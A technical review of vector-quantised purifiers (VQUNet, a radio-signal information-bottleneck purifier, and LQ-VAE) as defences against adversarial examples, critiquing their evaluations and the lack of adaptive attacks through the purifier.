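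### A codebook at every depth

VQUNet is shaped like a U-Net. Its encoder blocks shrink a 32-by-32 image step by step to a 2-by-2 grid of 512-dimensional vectors. Its decoder blocks then double the grid's width at each step until the image is back to full size. The fine grids at the shallow levels hold edges and texture, while the coarse grids at the deep levels hold the general content of the image.

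A plain autoencoder would have to rebuild the whole image from the 2-by-2 grid. A U-Net's skip connections restore detail by linking each encoder level to the decoder level of the same size, but they can also carry a perturbation around the bottleneck. Santhirasekaram and colleagues treated skip connections as optional in their segmentation network. VQUNet keeps them and quantises each one with its own codebook. The decoder then receives only codewords, so the skip connections no longer give a perturbation a continuous path around the bottleneck.

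The drawback is that the finer grids have many more positions, and an attacker needs to flip codes at only some of them.

### Training and the class-grouped codebook

The training loss has the same three parts as that of the original vector-quantised autoencoder:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{rec}} + \beta L_E + L_Q.$$

Here $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction loss (mean squared error), $L_E$ the commitment loss and $L_Q$ the codebook loss. Both weights were 1, and other values changed the speed of training only in about the first 30 passes through the data. Training uses no attacked images, so unlike Defense-VAE, VQUNet doesn't depend on anticipating which attacks will be used.

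To implement the straight-through gradient, the network computes the gap $o = q - a$ between the chosen codeword $q$ and the encoder's vector $a$, treats $o$ as a constant, and passes $q^* = a + o$ to the decoder. (The thesis defines $L_E$ as the squared distance between $q^*$ and $a$. Taken literally, that distance depends only on the constant $o$, so the term would have no gradient and no effect. The code presumably treats $q^*$ as a constant there.)

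After each gradient step, a second step adjusts the codebooks to prevent collapse. If an image produces $M$ vectors at some depth and the data has $C$ classes, the codebook for that depth has $K = C \times M$ codewords, one for each combination of class and position. The update sorts the images in the current batch by class. For class $c$ and position $m$, it averages the codewords $e_{c,m,i}$ that the quantiser chose for the $n_c$ images of that class, and moves the matching codeword $\theta_{c,m}$ a fifth of the way towards the average:

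$$\theta_{c,m} \leftarrow (1-\omega)\,\theta_{c,m} + \frac{\omega}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} e_{c,m,i}, \qquad \omega = 0.2.$$

This update quickly moves idle codewords to where the network can use them. If the average stayed fixed, a codeword would cover about 89% of the distance to it in ten steps, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. But the update averages codewords, whereas the usual moving-average method averages the encoder's vectors. An average of codewords can't lie outside the region they already span, so the update can only draw them together. If every image used the same codeword at position $m$, the update would pull all ten codewords for that position towards it. Only the gradient step can spread them out. Zhixun He doesn't report how many codewords the trained network used, or how it performed without the extra update, so it is unclear how well the update prevents collapse.

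The rule also needs class labels for the training images, which an ordinary vector-quantised autoencoder does not need. At test time the quantiser ignores the groups and picks the nearest codeword from the whole codebook, so a picture of a cat can use codewords from the truck group. If the groups specialise, a flip from one group to another could change the features that determine the label.

VQUNet ties the size of each codebook to the number of positions, which makes the shallow codebooks very large. With ten classes, a 2-by-2 grid has 40 codewords and carries at most 21 bits. A 16-by-16 grid, which would result from halving a CIFAR-10 image once, has 2,560 codewords and carries up to about 2,900 bits. This helps explain how VQUNet can preserve so much detail. It also means most of the information reaches the decoder through the grids with the most positions to attack.

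### Accuracy on clean and attacked images

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing in ten classes. The classifier was a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a common type of image network, retrained on VQUNet's reconstructions. The experiments compared VQUNet with three other purifiers. The first was Defense-VAE. The second, from He and Singhal's *Adversarial Defense Through High Frequency Loss Variational Autoencoder Decoder and Bayesian Update* (2021), is a VAE with an extra loss that compares the edges in the image with those in its reconstruction. The third, Defense-CycleGAN, also by He and Singhal, passes the image through one network that removes noise and another that restores detail.

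On clean images, the classifier's accuracy with each purifier was as follows.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.03% | 94.31% |
| VQUNet | 93.08% | 93.39% |
| Defense-CycleGAN | 91.78% | 93.13% |
| High-frequency-loss VAE | 86.51% | 92.81% |
| Defense-VAE | 78.84% | 92.83% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the four purifiers score within 0.6 points of each other. They differ much more on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where the two VAEs, which tend to blur images, do worst.

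Zhixun He tested VQUNet against FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the basic iterative method, which repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does. Each attack ran over a range of perturbation budgets, though the thesis doesn't explain how the budget was set for Carlini-Wagner, which normally has none. Without a purifier, accuracy fell below 10% under every attack. With VQUNet, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST stayed at or above 90% at every budget, while each rival dropped below 90% for at least one. On CIFAR-10, VQUNet was more accurate than all three rivals at every budget, and its accuracy fell more slowly as the budget grew. The thesis plots the CIFAR-10 results as curves and gives no figures for the size of the lead.

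The comparison left out part of the 2021 defence, a vote among randomly chosen extra classifiers that added 3 to 5 points of accuracy. With the vote, He and Singhal had reported more than 93% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under the same four types of attack, although with different classifiers. Leaving out the vote is reasonable when comparing purifiers, but the comparison therefore doesn't show that VQUNet beats the complete defence.

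### How much the codebooks contribute

To isolate the effect of the codebooks, the VQUNet paper compares the network with a nearly identical one without quantisers, using images attacked with FGSM. VQUNet's reconstructions stayed closer to the clean images, and its encoder's outputs changed much less under attack. The second finding is hard to interpret because two separately trained networks may use different scales for their features.

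A comparison within VQUNet avoids that problem. At all three depths measured, the attack changed the vectors less on average after rounding than before. Rounding evenly spread values would have left the average change the same, so the drop suggests that the encoder's vectors cluster near codewords. Large perturbations may also have pushed some vectors past the outermost codewords, where rounding pulls them back. The lower average could still include a few large jumps. The perturbations were also designed to fool a classifier, not to push the encoder's vectors across a border between codewords.

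He also measured the share of codes that changed under attack. It rose steeply at small budgets and then levelled off, and deep codes changed less often than shallow ones. He takes the levelling off to show that the quantiser keeps a similar selection of codes under strong attacks. It could equally mean that the codes that flip easily had already flipped, since changing a code a second time doesn't raise the share. The steep rise at the start is more informative, because He attributes the defence to small perturbations usually leaving the nearest codeword the same, yet many vectors evidently lay close enough to a border for a small perturbation to flip them.

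Fan, Qin and colleagues, in *One-index vector quantization based adversarial attack on image classification*, fooled classifiers on 55.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 77.4% of Fashion-MNIST images by changing one codeword index in each image after compression by vector quantisation. Their attacker edits the compressed data directly and can choose any codeword, whereas someone attacking VQUNet can change an index only by altering pixels. VQUNet's decoder also combines codes from several depths, which may reduce the effect of any one of them.

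VQUNet also argues that however far an attacker pushes a vector, the decoder still receives one of the learned codewords, so its input stays within the usual range. This is true, and it may well prevent badly garbled reconstructions. But the codewords that describe a different object are also in that range, and an attacker only needs the classifier to misclassify the image.

None of these comparisons measured classification accuracy. Without an accuracy figure for the network that lacks quantisers, we can't tell how much of VQUNet's lead comes from the codebooks. Some of it could come from the skip connections, which would preserve detail even without quantisation.

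### The effect of retraining the classifier

Retraining the classifier may also account for part of the lead. Li and Ji measured this effect for Defense-VAE, again with attacks made against the classifier alone. With the purifier unchanged, retraining the classifiers on reconstructed images raised average accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 79.24% to 84.50%. For one classifier under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy rose from 64.38% to 86.21%.

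Such a gain has two plausible causes. A retrained classifier learns to recognise objects despite the purifier's typical distortions, such as blur. It also has new weights, so perturbations computed for the old weights may no longer fool it. The first would be a real benefit, but the second would disappear once the attacker used the new weights.

The gain from retraining the classifier probably varies between purifiers. Li and Ji note that Defense-GAN's designers found retraining made almost no difference. VQUNet distorts images less than a VAE does, so retraining its classifier may help less. But Zhixun He reports no results for VQUNet with the original classifier, and doesn't say whether the classifiers used with the rival purifiers were also retrained. If they weren't, the comparison favoured VQUNet.

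### The missing attack through VQUNet

The thesis describes its attacks as a mixture of "white-box" and "black-box". Half of the attacked images came from white-box attacks on the Wide ResNet, and the other half from attacks on three DenseNets, which have a different architecture. White-box here means that the attacker knows the target classifier's structure and weights. The thesis describes no attack that computes gradients through VQUNet or runs the purifier while searching for a perturbation. All the reported robust accuracies are therefore for classifier-only attacks.

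The white-box half may have been weaker still. He doesn't say whether those attacks used the Wide ResNet's weights from before or after retraining. If they used the earlier weights, the attacker lacked the correct weights even for the classifier.

Without a purifier, accuracy was below 10% on the mixture, so it must have been below 20% on the DenseNet half. Perturbations made for one classifier therefore worked well on another, but they worked much less well after passing through VQUNet. This is useful evidence that VQUNet helps against an attacker who doesn't know the purifier is there.

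He and Singhal had already run a more demanding test on their earlier defence in the 2021 paper. They pointed out that most previous work assumed the attacker knew nothing about the defence, then joined the purifier to a classifier and attacked the two as one network. Accuracy fell for all three defences they tested this way: their own, Defense-VAE and Defense-GAN. The attack could have been stronger, because each perturbation targeted only one of the voting classifiers. The VQUNet chapter reports no such test. It lists gradient obfuscation as a standard type of defence, but the thesis does not cite the 2018 paper in which Athalye and colleagues broke defences of that type.

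A full-pipeline attack would have needed little new code. The variable $q^*$ that carries gradients past the quantiser in training could also carry them from the classifier's loss back to the pixels, so PGD could run on the whole system. BPDA is even simpler if it treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this approximation is relatively effective against purifiers that barely change a clean image, such as JPEG compression, and much less effective against purifiers based on diffusion models, which change it more. If VQUNet's reconstructions are as faithful as its clean accuracy suggests, that faithfulness, though useful in a purifier, could make it easier to attack. An attacker could also train a differentiable copy of the purifier, as *Keep It Real* (2025) mentions.

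Researchers now expect purifiers to be tested against adaptive attacks. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) argue that a purifier is effective only if it withstands strong adaptive attacks, including those by an attacker who knows any random numbers it uses. VQUNet as described uses none at test time. No adaptive attack on VQUNet appears to have been published as of December 2026, so its accuracy against an attacker who knows about the purifier remains unknown.

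## Radio signal classification: a discrete and a continuous bottleneck compared

The VQUNet experiments gave no accuracy for the same purifier without its quantisers. The radio experiments in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* come closer to that comparison. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic placed a vector-quantised autoencoder and an ordinary VAE of matching design in front of the same classifier. They also built a quantiser into a classifier, which then needs no purifier. The quantised purifier did far better than the VAE, but the attacks were computed without accounting for either purifier. They computed attacks through the codebook only for the classifier with the built-in quantiser.

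### Recognising a modulation type

A radio transmitter sends bits by varying a carrier wave, and the scheme it uses is called its modulation. Automatic modulation classification identifies this scheme from a recording, for example to monitor who is using which frequencies. The experiments covered six schemes. The bits set the strength of the wave in 4ASK and 8PAM, its phase in 16PSK, and both in 32QAM-X. 2FSK switches between two frequencies, and OFDM256 spreads the bits over many carriers at once.

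A receiver records each sample as two numbers, I and Q, which together give the wave's strength and phase at that moment. Each signal had 1,024 samples, so the classifier received 2,048 numbers per signal. The signals came from a software library and contained little noise. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic consider an attacker who alters recordings in storage or in transit between parts of a mobile network, not one who transmits interference.

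They used L-infinity budgets from 0.05, which they call insignificant, to 0.2, which they call barely perceptible. The second label is doubtful. Garuso, Kokalj-Filipovic and Kaasaragadda (2025) give the signals' standard deviation as 0.25 in an earlier paper on the same six types, *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space*. If the newer experiments scaled the signals in the same way, an FGSM perturbation has 16% of the signal's power at a budget of 0.1, since $(0.1/0.25)^2 = 0.16$, and 64% at 0.2.

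### From the information bottleneck to a training loss

Both quantised models come from the information bottleneck, a principle for deciding what a compressed description should keep. It looks for a latent description $Z$ of the input $X$ that maximises

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X),$$

where $Y$ is the thing to predict. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits that seeing $A$ reveals about $B$. A good $Z$ therefore reveals a lot about the label and little else about the signal, and a larger $\beta$ forces more compression. If an adversarial perturbation is surplus detail, the hope is that compression will remove it.

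Neither term can usually be computed for a neural network. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced each with a bound. Let $q(y|z)$ be the network's prediction of the label from the latent description, and $r(z)$ a fixed guess at how often each description occurs overall. Because a Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative,

$$I(Z;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}[\log q(y|z)] + H(Y), \qquad I(Z;X) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z))\big].$$

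The entropy of the labels, $H(Y)$, depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. What remains is the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y|z) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z))\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and the second penalises descriptions that depend heavily on the particular input. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic applied this objective to codewords and added the usual codebook and commitment losses. In the purifier, squared reconstruction error replaces the classification loss, and $\beta$ is 0.01.

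That replacement removes much of the theory's appeal for the purifier. If the target $Y$ is the signal $X$ itself, the objective becomes $(1-\beta)\,I(Z;X)$, which no longer separates what identifies the modulation from what doesn't. The loss still trades fidelity against compression, but only because it bounds the two terms differently. A purifier trained this way keeps whatever would add a lot to the squared error if it were lost. Binucci and Banelli (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization*, found that under a fixed bit budget, quantisers designed for the prediction target consistently beat those designed for reconstruction. Their tests had no attacker, but the results support putting the quantiser inside the classifier.

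The theory also has a more general gap. Mutual information is an average over ordinary signals, so a low value doesn't limit how far one carefully altered signal can move the description. With six equally common types, the label takes up at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits, and an attacker wants to change those bits.

### Choosing codewords at random

The quantiser in these models doesn't always take the nearest codeword. It draws codeword $k$ with a probability that falls with its squared distance from the encoder's vector $z$:

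$$p(k|x) = \frac{e^{-\|z-e_k\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|z-e_j\|^2}}.$$

The radio papers print only the numerator, but *Variational Information Bottleneck on Vector Quantized Autoencoders* (Wu and Flierl, 2018) gives the full formula. If $r$ gives all $K$ codewords equal probability, the divergence is $\log K$ minus the entropy of the draw. The encoder can therefore lower the loss by making the draw less predictable, which a nearest-codeword quantiser doesn't allow. During training, Gumbel-Softmax replaces the draw with a random but differentiable blend of codewords.

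The same group first used the randomness in a system for generating synthetic radio signals, not as a defence. *ReFormer* (Kaasaragadda and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2025) describes that system, and Garuso and colleagues say the randomness is meant to prevent collapse.

Drawing the codeword at random weakens the geometric argument for quantisation, because a random draw has no codeword margin. In the earlier example, the vector is at $(0.4, 0)$ and the codewords are at $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$. A nearest-codeword quantiser returns the same codeword after a shift of 0.5 towards the second one. The random quantiser picks the second codeword 8% of the time before the shift and 40% of the time after it. The size of this effect depends on scale. If all the distances were ten times as large, the draw would almost always return the nearest codeword.

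### How much fits through

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic report a compression ratio of about 146, which is correct for a signal of 2,048 numbers stored at 32 bits each. Such a signal takes 65,536 bits. The purifier encodes it as 64 codewords from a codebook of 128, which takes $64 \times 7 = 448$ bits, and $65{,}536/448 \approx 146.3$. The ratio is this high partly because 32 bits per number is generous. At 16 bits it would be about 73.

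For most modulation types, the purifier's 448-bit description is too small to record the whole message a signal carries. Garuso and colleagues sampled every type except 2FSK at two samples per symbol, so a signal holds about 512 symbols. A 4ASK signal, at 2 bits per symbol, therefore carries about 1,024 bits of random message, and a 16PSK signal, at 4 bits per symbol, carries about 2,048. The purifier can still pass on a waveform of a recognisable type, so it is a defence for modulation classifiers but not for receivers that decode the data.

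The researchers tried codeword lengths from 64 to 512 and codebooks of 64 to 256 entries. They report only that codebooks with 128 or more entries had an advantage and that the effect of codeword length varied with codebook size, without figures for individual combinations. Codeword length affects the width of the bottleneck more than codebook size does. The encoder outputs 32,768 numbers per signal, which make 512 codewords of length 64 or 64 codewords of length 512. With a 128-entry codebook, these take 3,584 bits and 448 bits respectively.

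Longer codewords may also expose each code to more of the perturbation. The encoder outputs 64 feature channels of 512 numbers each, so a codeword of length 512 could describe one channel across the entire signal. Every code would then depend on samples throughout the recording, and an attacker could use perturbations anywhere in the signal to flip it. The papers don't describe how the output is divided into codewords of this length.

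### The purifier and the matching VAE

At a budget of 0.1 the results were as follows.

| System | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Network that supplied the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 100% | not stated | about 33% | Plain classifier |
| VAE, then plain classifier | not stated | 84% | 54% | Plain classifier |
| Quantised purifier, then plain classifier | not stated | above 95% | above 95% | Plain classifier |
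| Classifier with built-in quantiser | 99.47% | above 90% | about 90% | The same classifier |

The figure of 95% is for "small to medium" perturbations, which presumably include 0.1. The last column has to be inferred, because Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic call all their attacks white-box. They write $\pi$ for the weights of the plain classifier, $\phi$ for those of the classifier with a quantiser and $\theta$ for those of the purifier, but mention only $\pi$ and $\phi$ when describing the attacks. In the 2025 paper, which used the same procedure, the group says explicitly that they made adversarial examples against the classifier and then passed the finished examples through the purifier. Both purifiers were therefore tested against classifier-only attacks, which did not differentiate through the purifier.

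The comparison is still fair in one respect, because both purifiers received perturbations made for the same classifier. He retrained the classifier on reconstructed signals for VQUNet, but this group did not, so new classifier weights can't explain the gain. Against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier, the quantised version removed much more of the perturbation than the VAE, with a gap of more than 40 points under PGD.

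It is less clear that quantisation caused the improvement, because models with matching architectures can still pass different numbers of bits. The quantised purifier can pass at most 448 bits. If the VAE keeps the encoder's 32,768 outputs, its latent description has 16 times as many numbers as the signal, and only the divergence penalty limits the information that passes through. The paper reports neither the VAE's latent size nor how much information it carried. A VAE with a much narrower latent layer or a heavier penalty might do as well. The experiment shows that this discrete bottleneck filtered transferred perturbations better than this continuous one, but the difference could come from width as much as from rounding.

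In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained another continuous purifier to recover clean radio signals from noisy ones. The user sets how much noise it assumes is in the input. At their chosen setting, accuracy was 70.0% without an attack and 42.3% under PGD at a budget of 0.1. At the highest assumed noise level, the figures were 37.7% and 39.0%, so the attack no longer made any real difference, but clean accuracy was much lower.

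These accuracies are much lower than those of the quantised purifier, but the task was harder because it had 24 modulation types, including close relatives such as 128QAM and 256QAM, and noisier signals. Liu and colleagues don't describe any attack through the denoiser either. After denoising, accuracy was slightly higher against AutoAttack than against PGD, although AutoAttack combines four attacks and is normally stronger. This would make sense if the attacks fitted the classifier closely and didn't account for the denoiser.

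A purifier may also add a weakness. Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication*, studied systems that compress images with a learned autoencoder before classifying them. They used an attack that pushes the encoder's output towards that of a different image, and concluded that the autoencoder gives an attacker an additional target. The radio purifier's encoder and decoder are the same kind of target, but a classifier-only attack does not target them.

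### Which codewords change under attack

The 2025 paper examines the codes more closely, using ordinary FGSM, PGD and a version of FGSM that preserves phase. The phase-preserving version computes the usual perturbation of I and Q, keeps only the change in amplitude and restores the original phase. For example, at a budget of 0.1, a sample at $(I, Q) = (0.3, 0.4)$ might move to $(0.4, 0.5)$. This raises its amplitude from 0.5 to about 0.64, and restoring the phase then gives about $(0.384, 0.512)$. Q has changed by 0.112, slightly more than the nominal budget.

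Because the quantiser is random, some codes differ between two passes of the same unaltered signal. Garuso and colleagues therefore measured how much an attack changed the codes relative to this baseline. Their Hamming distance counts the positions whose codeword changed, and their set distance counts the codewords that appear in only one of the two encodings. They divided each distance by its value for two passes without an attack, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the attack changed the codes no more than the quantiser's randomness does.

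At a budget of 0.3 with phase preserved, 2FSK had the lowest Hamming distance of the six types but the highest set distance. Few positions changed, but those that did often switched to codewords that 2FSK signals don't normally use. The group suggests that a simple waveform needs only a few of the 128 shared codewords, which leaves many others for an attack to reach. This is a real case of the risk from idle codewords, although these were idle only for 2FSK. The classifier still recognised 2FSK, probably because its constant strength sets it apart from most of the other types.

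The purifier worked poorly against large perturbations. At a budget of 0.3 with phase preserved, it restored the two amplitude modulations but not 16PSK, 32QAM-X or OFDM256, even though the attack was designed to degrade amplitude modulations. Under PGD at the same budget, it recovered only 2FSK. Garuso and colleagues call this budget unreasonable and easy to detect. They place the turning point just above 0.2, near the signals' own standard deviation of 0.25.

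In the 2026 experiments, with 1,000 signals per type, the set distance was smaller for the classifier with a built-in quantiser than for the purifier, but the purifier was slightly more accurate. This is another sign that counting changed codes is a poor way to measure damage. The two models also have different codebooks, and their draws may differ in randomness. Because the measure divides by that randomness, a less predictable quantiser would look more stable.

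### An attack through the built-in quantiser

The classifier with a built-in quantiser uses the purifier's encoder and quantiser design but has a classification head instead of a decoder. Like the segmentation network of Santhirasekaram and colleagues, it performs its task directly from the codewords. The attacker used this classifier's own gradients, so its 90% under PGD was measured against an attack on the whole defended system. That makes it better evidence of robustness than the purifier's higher 95%. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic conclude that the purifier is slightly more robust, but the comparison can't support that because the two systems were tested against different kinds of attack. They also chose the codebook that suited the purifier best.

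The strength of the attack is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report the number of PGD steps, the step size, the number of random restarts or how the attack computed gradients through the quantiser. It also doesn't mention EOT, although each pass through the network involves 64 random draws. When Hoang and colleagues test their own purifier, they instead fix the random seed for both the defence and the attacker, which makes the defence deterministic, and run 20 or 200 steps of BPDA. Either EOT or a fixed seed would work on the radio classifier, and the blend of codewords used in training could supply the gradient.

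The plain classifier's result suggests that the attack may have been weak. PGD left it with 33% accuracy, even though it has no quantiser to obstruct gradients and random guessing would be right 17% of the time. A strong untargeted attack usually pushes an undefended classifier's accuracy well below that of guessing. The resilience of 2FSK might account for about half of the remaining accuracy. Too few attack steps could account for the rest, and would also make the quantised classifier look more robust than it is.

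Continuous information-bottleneck classifiers have already failed this kind of check. Alemi and colleagues (2016) reported that theirs were much more robust than ordinary networks, and reasoned that small perturbations do not easily pass through a random latent representation. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) attacked such classifiers on MNIST using PGD with 40 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.2, and accuracy fell to zero as they added random restarts. On CIFAR-10, a related model that looked robust under ordinary PGD kept at most 15.8% accuracy under a stronger set of attacks. Korshunova and colleagues attributed the apparent robustness to gradient masking and asked that later work on information bottlenecks include basic checks for it.

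One of their examples also shows why the objective alone may not be enough. They built a task with two features. The first always gave the right label and was hard to change, while the second was right 90% of the time and easy to change. An ideal information bottleneck would use only the first, but the classifier they trained used both, so an attacker could fool it by changing the second.

The results of Furutanpey and colleagues contain a similar warning sign. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy by 87 points and FGSM reduced it by 75. With a bottleneck near the output, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy by only 7 points, while FGSM still reduced it by 40. Athalye lists a one-step attack beating an iterative one as a symptom of obfuscated gradients. A less worrying explanation is that the Carlini-Wagner attack stops at the smallest perturbation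 that works, which a little randomness in the network can undo. In either case, the 7-point drop is little evidence of what a persistent attacker could do.

A quantised classifier might be more robust than these continuous ones. Korshunova and colleagues didn't test one, and the radio results show a large benefit under the attacks that Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic ran. Repeating PGD with many restarts and averaged gradients would take little compute. So would replacing the random draw with the nearest codeword at test time, which would show how much of the 90% depends on the randomness. Garuso's master's thesis, *Adversarial Robustness in Signal Classification Through Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck* (July 2026), extends the work to MNIST and lists "adaptive methods" among its attacks. Its abstract doesn't name those methods or give any accuracies, and the thesis is under embargo until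 July 2027.

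## LQ-VAE: binary latent codes and a first attack through the purifier

The experiments on VQUNet and the radio purifier used only attacks that ignored the purifier. LQ-VAE, an older purifier, had a harder test because its designers also attacked the purifier and classifier as one system, although that attack took only a single step. Kyatham and colleagues introduced LQ-VAE in 2019 in *Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience*. It is a VAE with a 64-bit latent code, and the L and Q stand for "Lipschitz-constrained" and "quantised". A theorem in the paper predicts that an attack will flip only about one of the 64 bits, but that prediction depends on a mismatch between two norms.

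### Sixty-four bits and no learned codebook

The encoder outputs 64 means and 64 standard deviations for each image. Training draws each latent number $\hat z_i$ from the corresponding normal distribution, and the VAE's prior is the standard normal distribution. A fixed rule then turns each number into a bit:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } |\hat z_i| \le \eta,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \eta = 0.67449.$$

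A standard normal variable falls within 0.67449 of zero half the time, so the two values are equally likely. The rule depends only on the magnitude of the latent number, so 0.9 and -0.9 both become -1.

LQ-VAE uses two fixed values and a fixed threshold, whereas a vector-quantised autoencoder learns its codewords. Its $2^{64}$ possible codes are the corners of a 64-dimensional cube. These corners are well separated because every bit flip moves the decoder's input by 2, while a learned codebook can contain near-duplicates. The encoder ends in fully connected layers, so each bit can depend on the whole image, and an attacker can use any pixel to flip any bit.

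Training does nothing to keep the latent numbers away from the threshold, whereas the commitment loss does this for a learned codebook. The standard normal density at 0.674 is about 80% of its peak, so many latent numbers lie close to the threshold.

To limit how far an attack can move them, Kyatham and colleagues added a penalty on the encoder's gradient:

$$\big(\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2 - K\big)^2.$$

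Here $f$ is the encoder and $K$ is the intended Lipschitz constant, which is 0.1 in the paper's calculations. The penalty encourages a small constant but doesn't enforce one. *Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) points out that penalties computed at sampled points can't guarantee that the constraint holds everywhere.

The rest of the training loss can also outweigh the penalty. *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs* (2019) analyses a case where training maximises $kW$ minus a penalty of $\frac{\rho}{2}(k-1)^2$, where $k$ is the network's Lipschitz constant and $W$ is a fixed positive number. Training then settles at $k = 1 + W/\rho$, which can be far above the target of 1. LQ-VAE's reconstruction loss similarly favours an encoder with a Lipschitz constant above its target, since images are easier to reconstruct when their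 latent representations are far apart.

### A second decoder for training

The threshold rule blocks gradients, as a nearest-codeword quantiser does. Instead of using the straight-through gradient to train the encoder, LQ-VAE has a second decoder, which receives the output of a smooth stand-in for the threshold:

$$\tilde H_i(\hat z) = \frac{\eta^2 - \hat z_i^2}{c + |\eta^2 - \hat z_i^2|}.$$

A smaller $c$ makes the curve steeper, and $c = 0$ gives the hard rule. With $c = 0.1$, latent numbers of 0.5 and 0.6 become about 0.67 and 0.49, whereas the hard rule would turn both into +1. The second decoder's reconstruction error trains the encoder. The first decoder trains separately on the hard bits and is the only decoder in the finished purifier.

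Training draws the latent numbers at random, so the first decoder receives several slightly different codes for the same image and must rebuild it from each. This should teach the decoder to tolerate a few flipped bits. Training doesn't require attacked images or a classifier, although adding PGD examples to the training data improved accuracy under FGSM by 5 to 10%.

### The bit-flip theorem

Suppose an attack shifts a latent number by $\delta_z$. If latent numbers follow the standard normal distribution, the probability that the bit flips is

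$$p = \int_{\eta-|\delta_z|}^{\eta+|\delta_z|} \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dt.$$

Kyatham and colleagues take the size of the shift to be 0.03, the product of the Lipschitz constant (0.1) and the FGSM budget (0.3), which gives a flip probability of 0.019 per bit. If the 64 bits flip independently, an attack would flip about 1.2 of them on average and leave the code unchanged for 29% of images. They calculate a probability of 0.12% that exactly six bits flip. The probability of six or more is about 0.14%.

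The formula averages over random latent numbers and assumes that each one moves in a direction unrelated to the nearest threshold, so about half of those near a threshold would move away from it. If an attacker could choose the direction for each number separately, every number within 0.03 of a threshold would flip, doubling the expected number of flips to 2.4. An attacker could also move the numbers that are easiest to flip further than the others.

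A larger error comes from the norms. The gradient penalty uses the L2 norm, so $K$ limits how far the encoder stretches L2 distances, but the budget of 0.3 is an L-infinity limit on each pixel. An MNIST image has $28 \times 28 = 784$ pixels. Changing every one by 0.3 produces an L2 change of

$$0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4.$$

The bound on the latent shift is therefore $0.1 \times 8.4 = 0.84$, which is 28 times the 0.03 in the theorem.

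The effect of a 0.84 shift would depend on how it is spread across the encoder's 64 outputs, and the paper doesn't say whether the constant applies to each output or to all of them together.

| Assumed shift | Expected flips out of 64 |
|---|---|
| 0.03 in every latent number, as in the paper | 1.2 |
| Total L2 shift of 0.84, spread evenly | 4.3 |
| Total L2 shift of 0.84, aimed at the numbers nearest a threshold | about 24 |
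| 0.84 in every latent number | 32 |

In the last row each bit flips half the time, so the attacked code would contain no information about the original. The figures in the last three rows are for the case where the encoder stretches the perturbation by its full constant. An attacker may not be able to achieve this in practice, but a bound has to cover it.

The theorem's two assumptions are also hard to reconcile. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two MNIST images are more than 28 apart in the L2 norm, so an encoder with an overall Lipschitz constant of 0.1 would place their latent vectors at most 2.8 apart. Two random points from a 64-dimensional standard normal distribution are typically about 11 apart. Either the encoder exceeded its intended constant, or most of the spread came from the random draws, which carry no information about the image.

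A smaller constant wouldn't make the argument work at this budget. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9. An encoder that gave the same code to all images within 8.4 of each other would probably confuse many digits with different labels. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* takes a more careful approach for VAEs with continuous latents. It derives the smallest input change that could alter the reconstruction by more than a chosen amount, and controls the Lipschitz constants of both the encoder and decoder so that the bound holds.

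### How many bits flipped in practice

Kyatham and colleagues counted the flipped bits on MNIST images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack and reported the results in their conference slides. Only 12% of the images had at most one flipped bit (fewer than 2% of their bits), and about 90% had at most three (fewer than 6%). Under the theorem, with its shift of 0.03, these shares would be 65% and 97%.

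The perturbations were probably small, too. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, fooling an undefended MNIST classifier took a mean L2 change of 1.45, about a sixth of the 8.4 that the FGSM budget allows. More bits flipped than predicted, even though the attack was probably much smaller than the largest one the theorem needs to cover. The encoder may have stretched the perturbations by more than 0.1, or the latent numbers may have clustered near the thresholds.

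Accuracy on these images was still above 97%, so the decoder or the classifier must have tolerated two or three wrong bits in most cases. This tolerance explains the result better than the supposed rarity of flips. The result does not show what happens when an attacker chooses which bits to flip.

### Attacks that ignored the purifier

The main experiments used three classifiers, two convolutional and one fully connected. Kyatham and colleagues attacked them with DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and FGSM at a budget of 0.3. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs which the classifiers sorted by gender, they attacked them with PGD and repeated FGSM as well. They compared LQ-VAE with Defense-GAN and with two kinds of adversarial training, one on PGD examples and one on FGSM examples.

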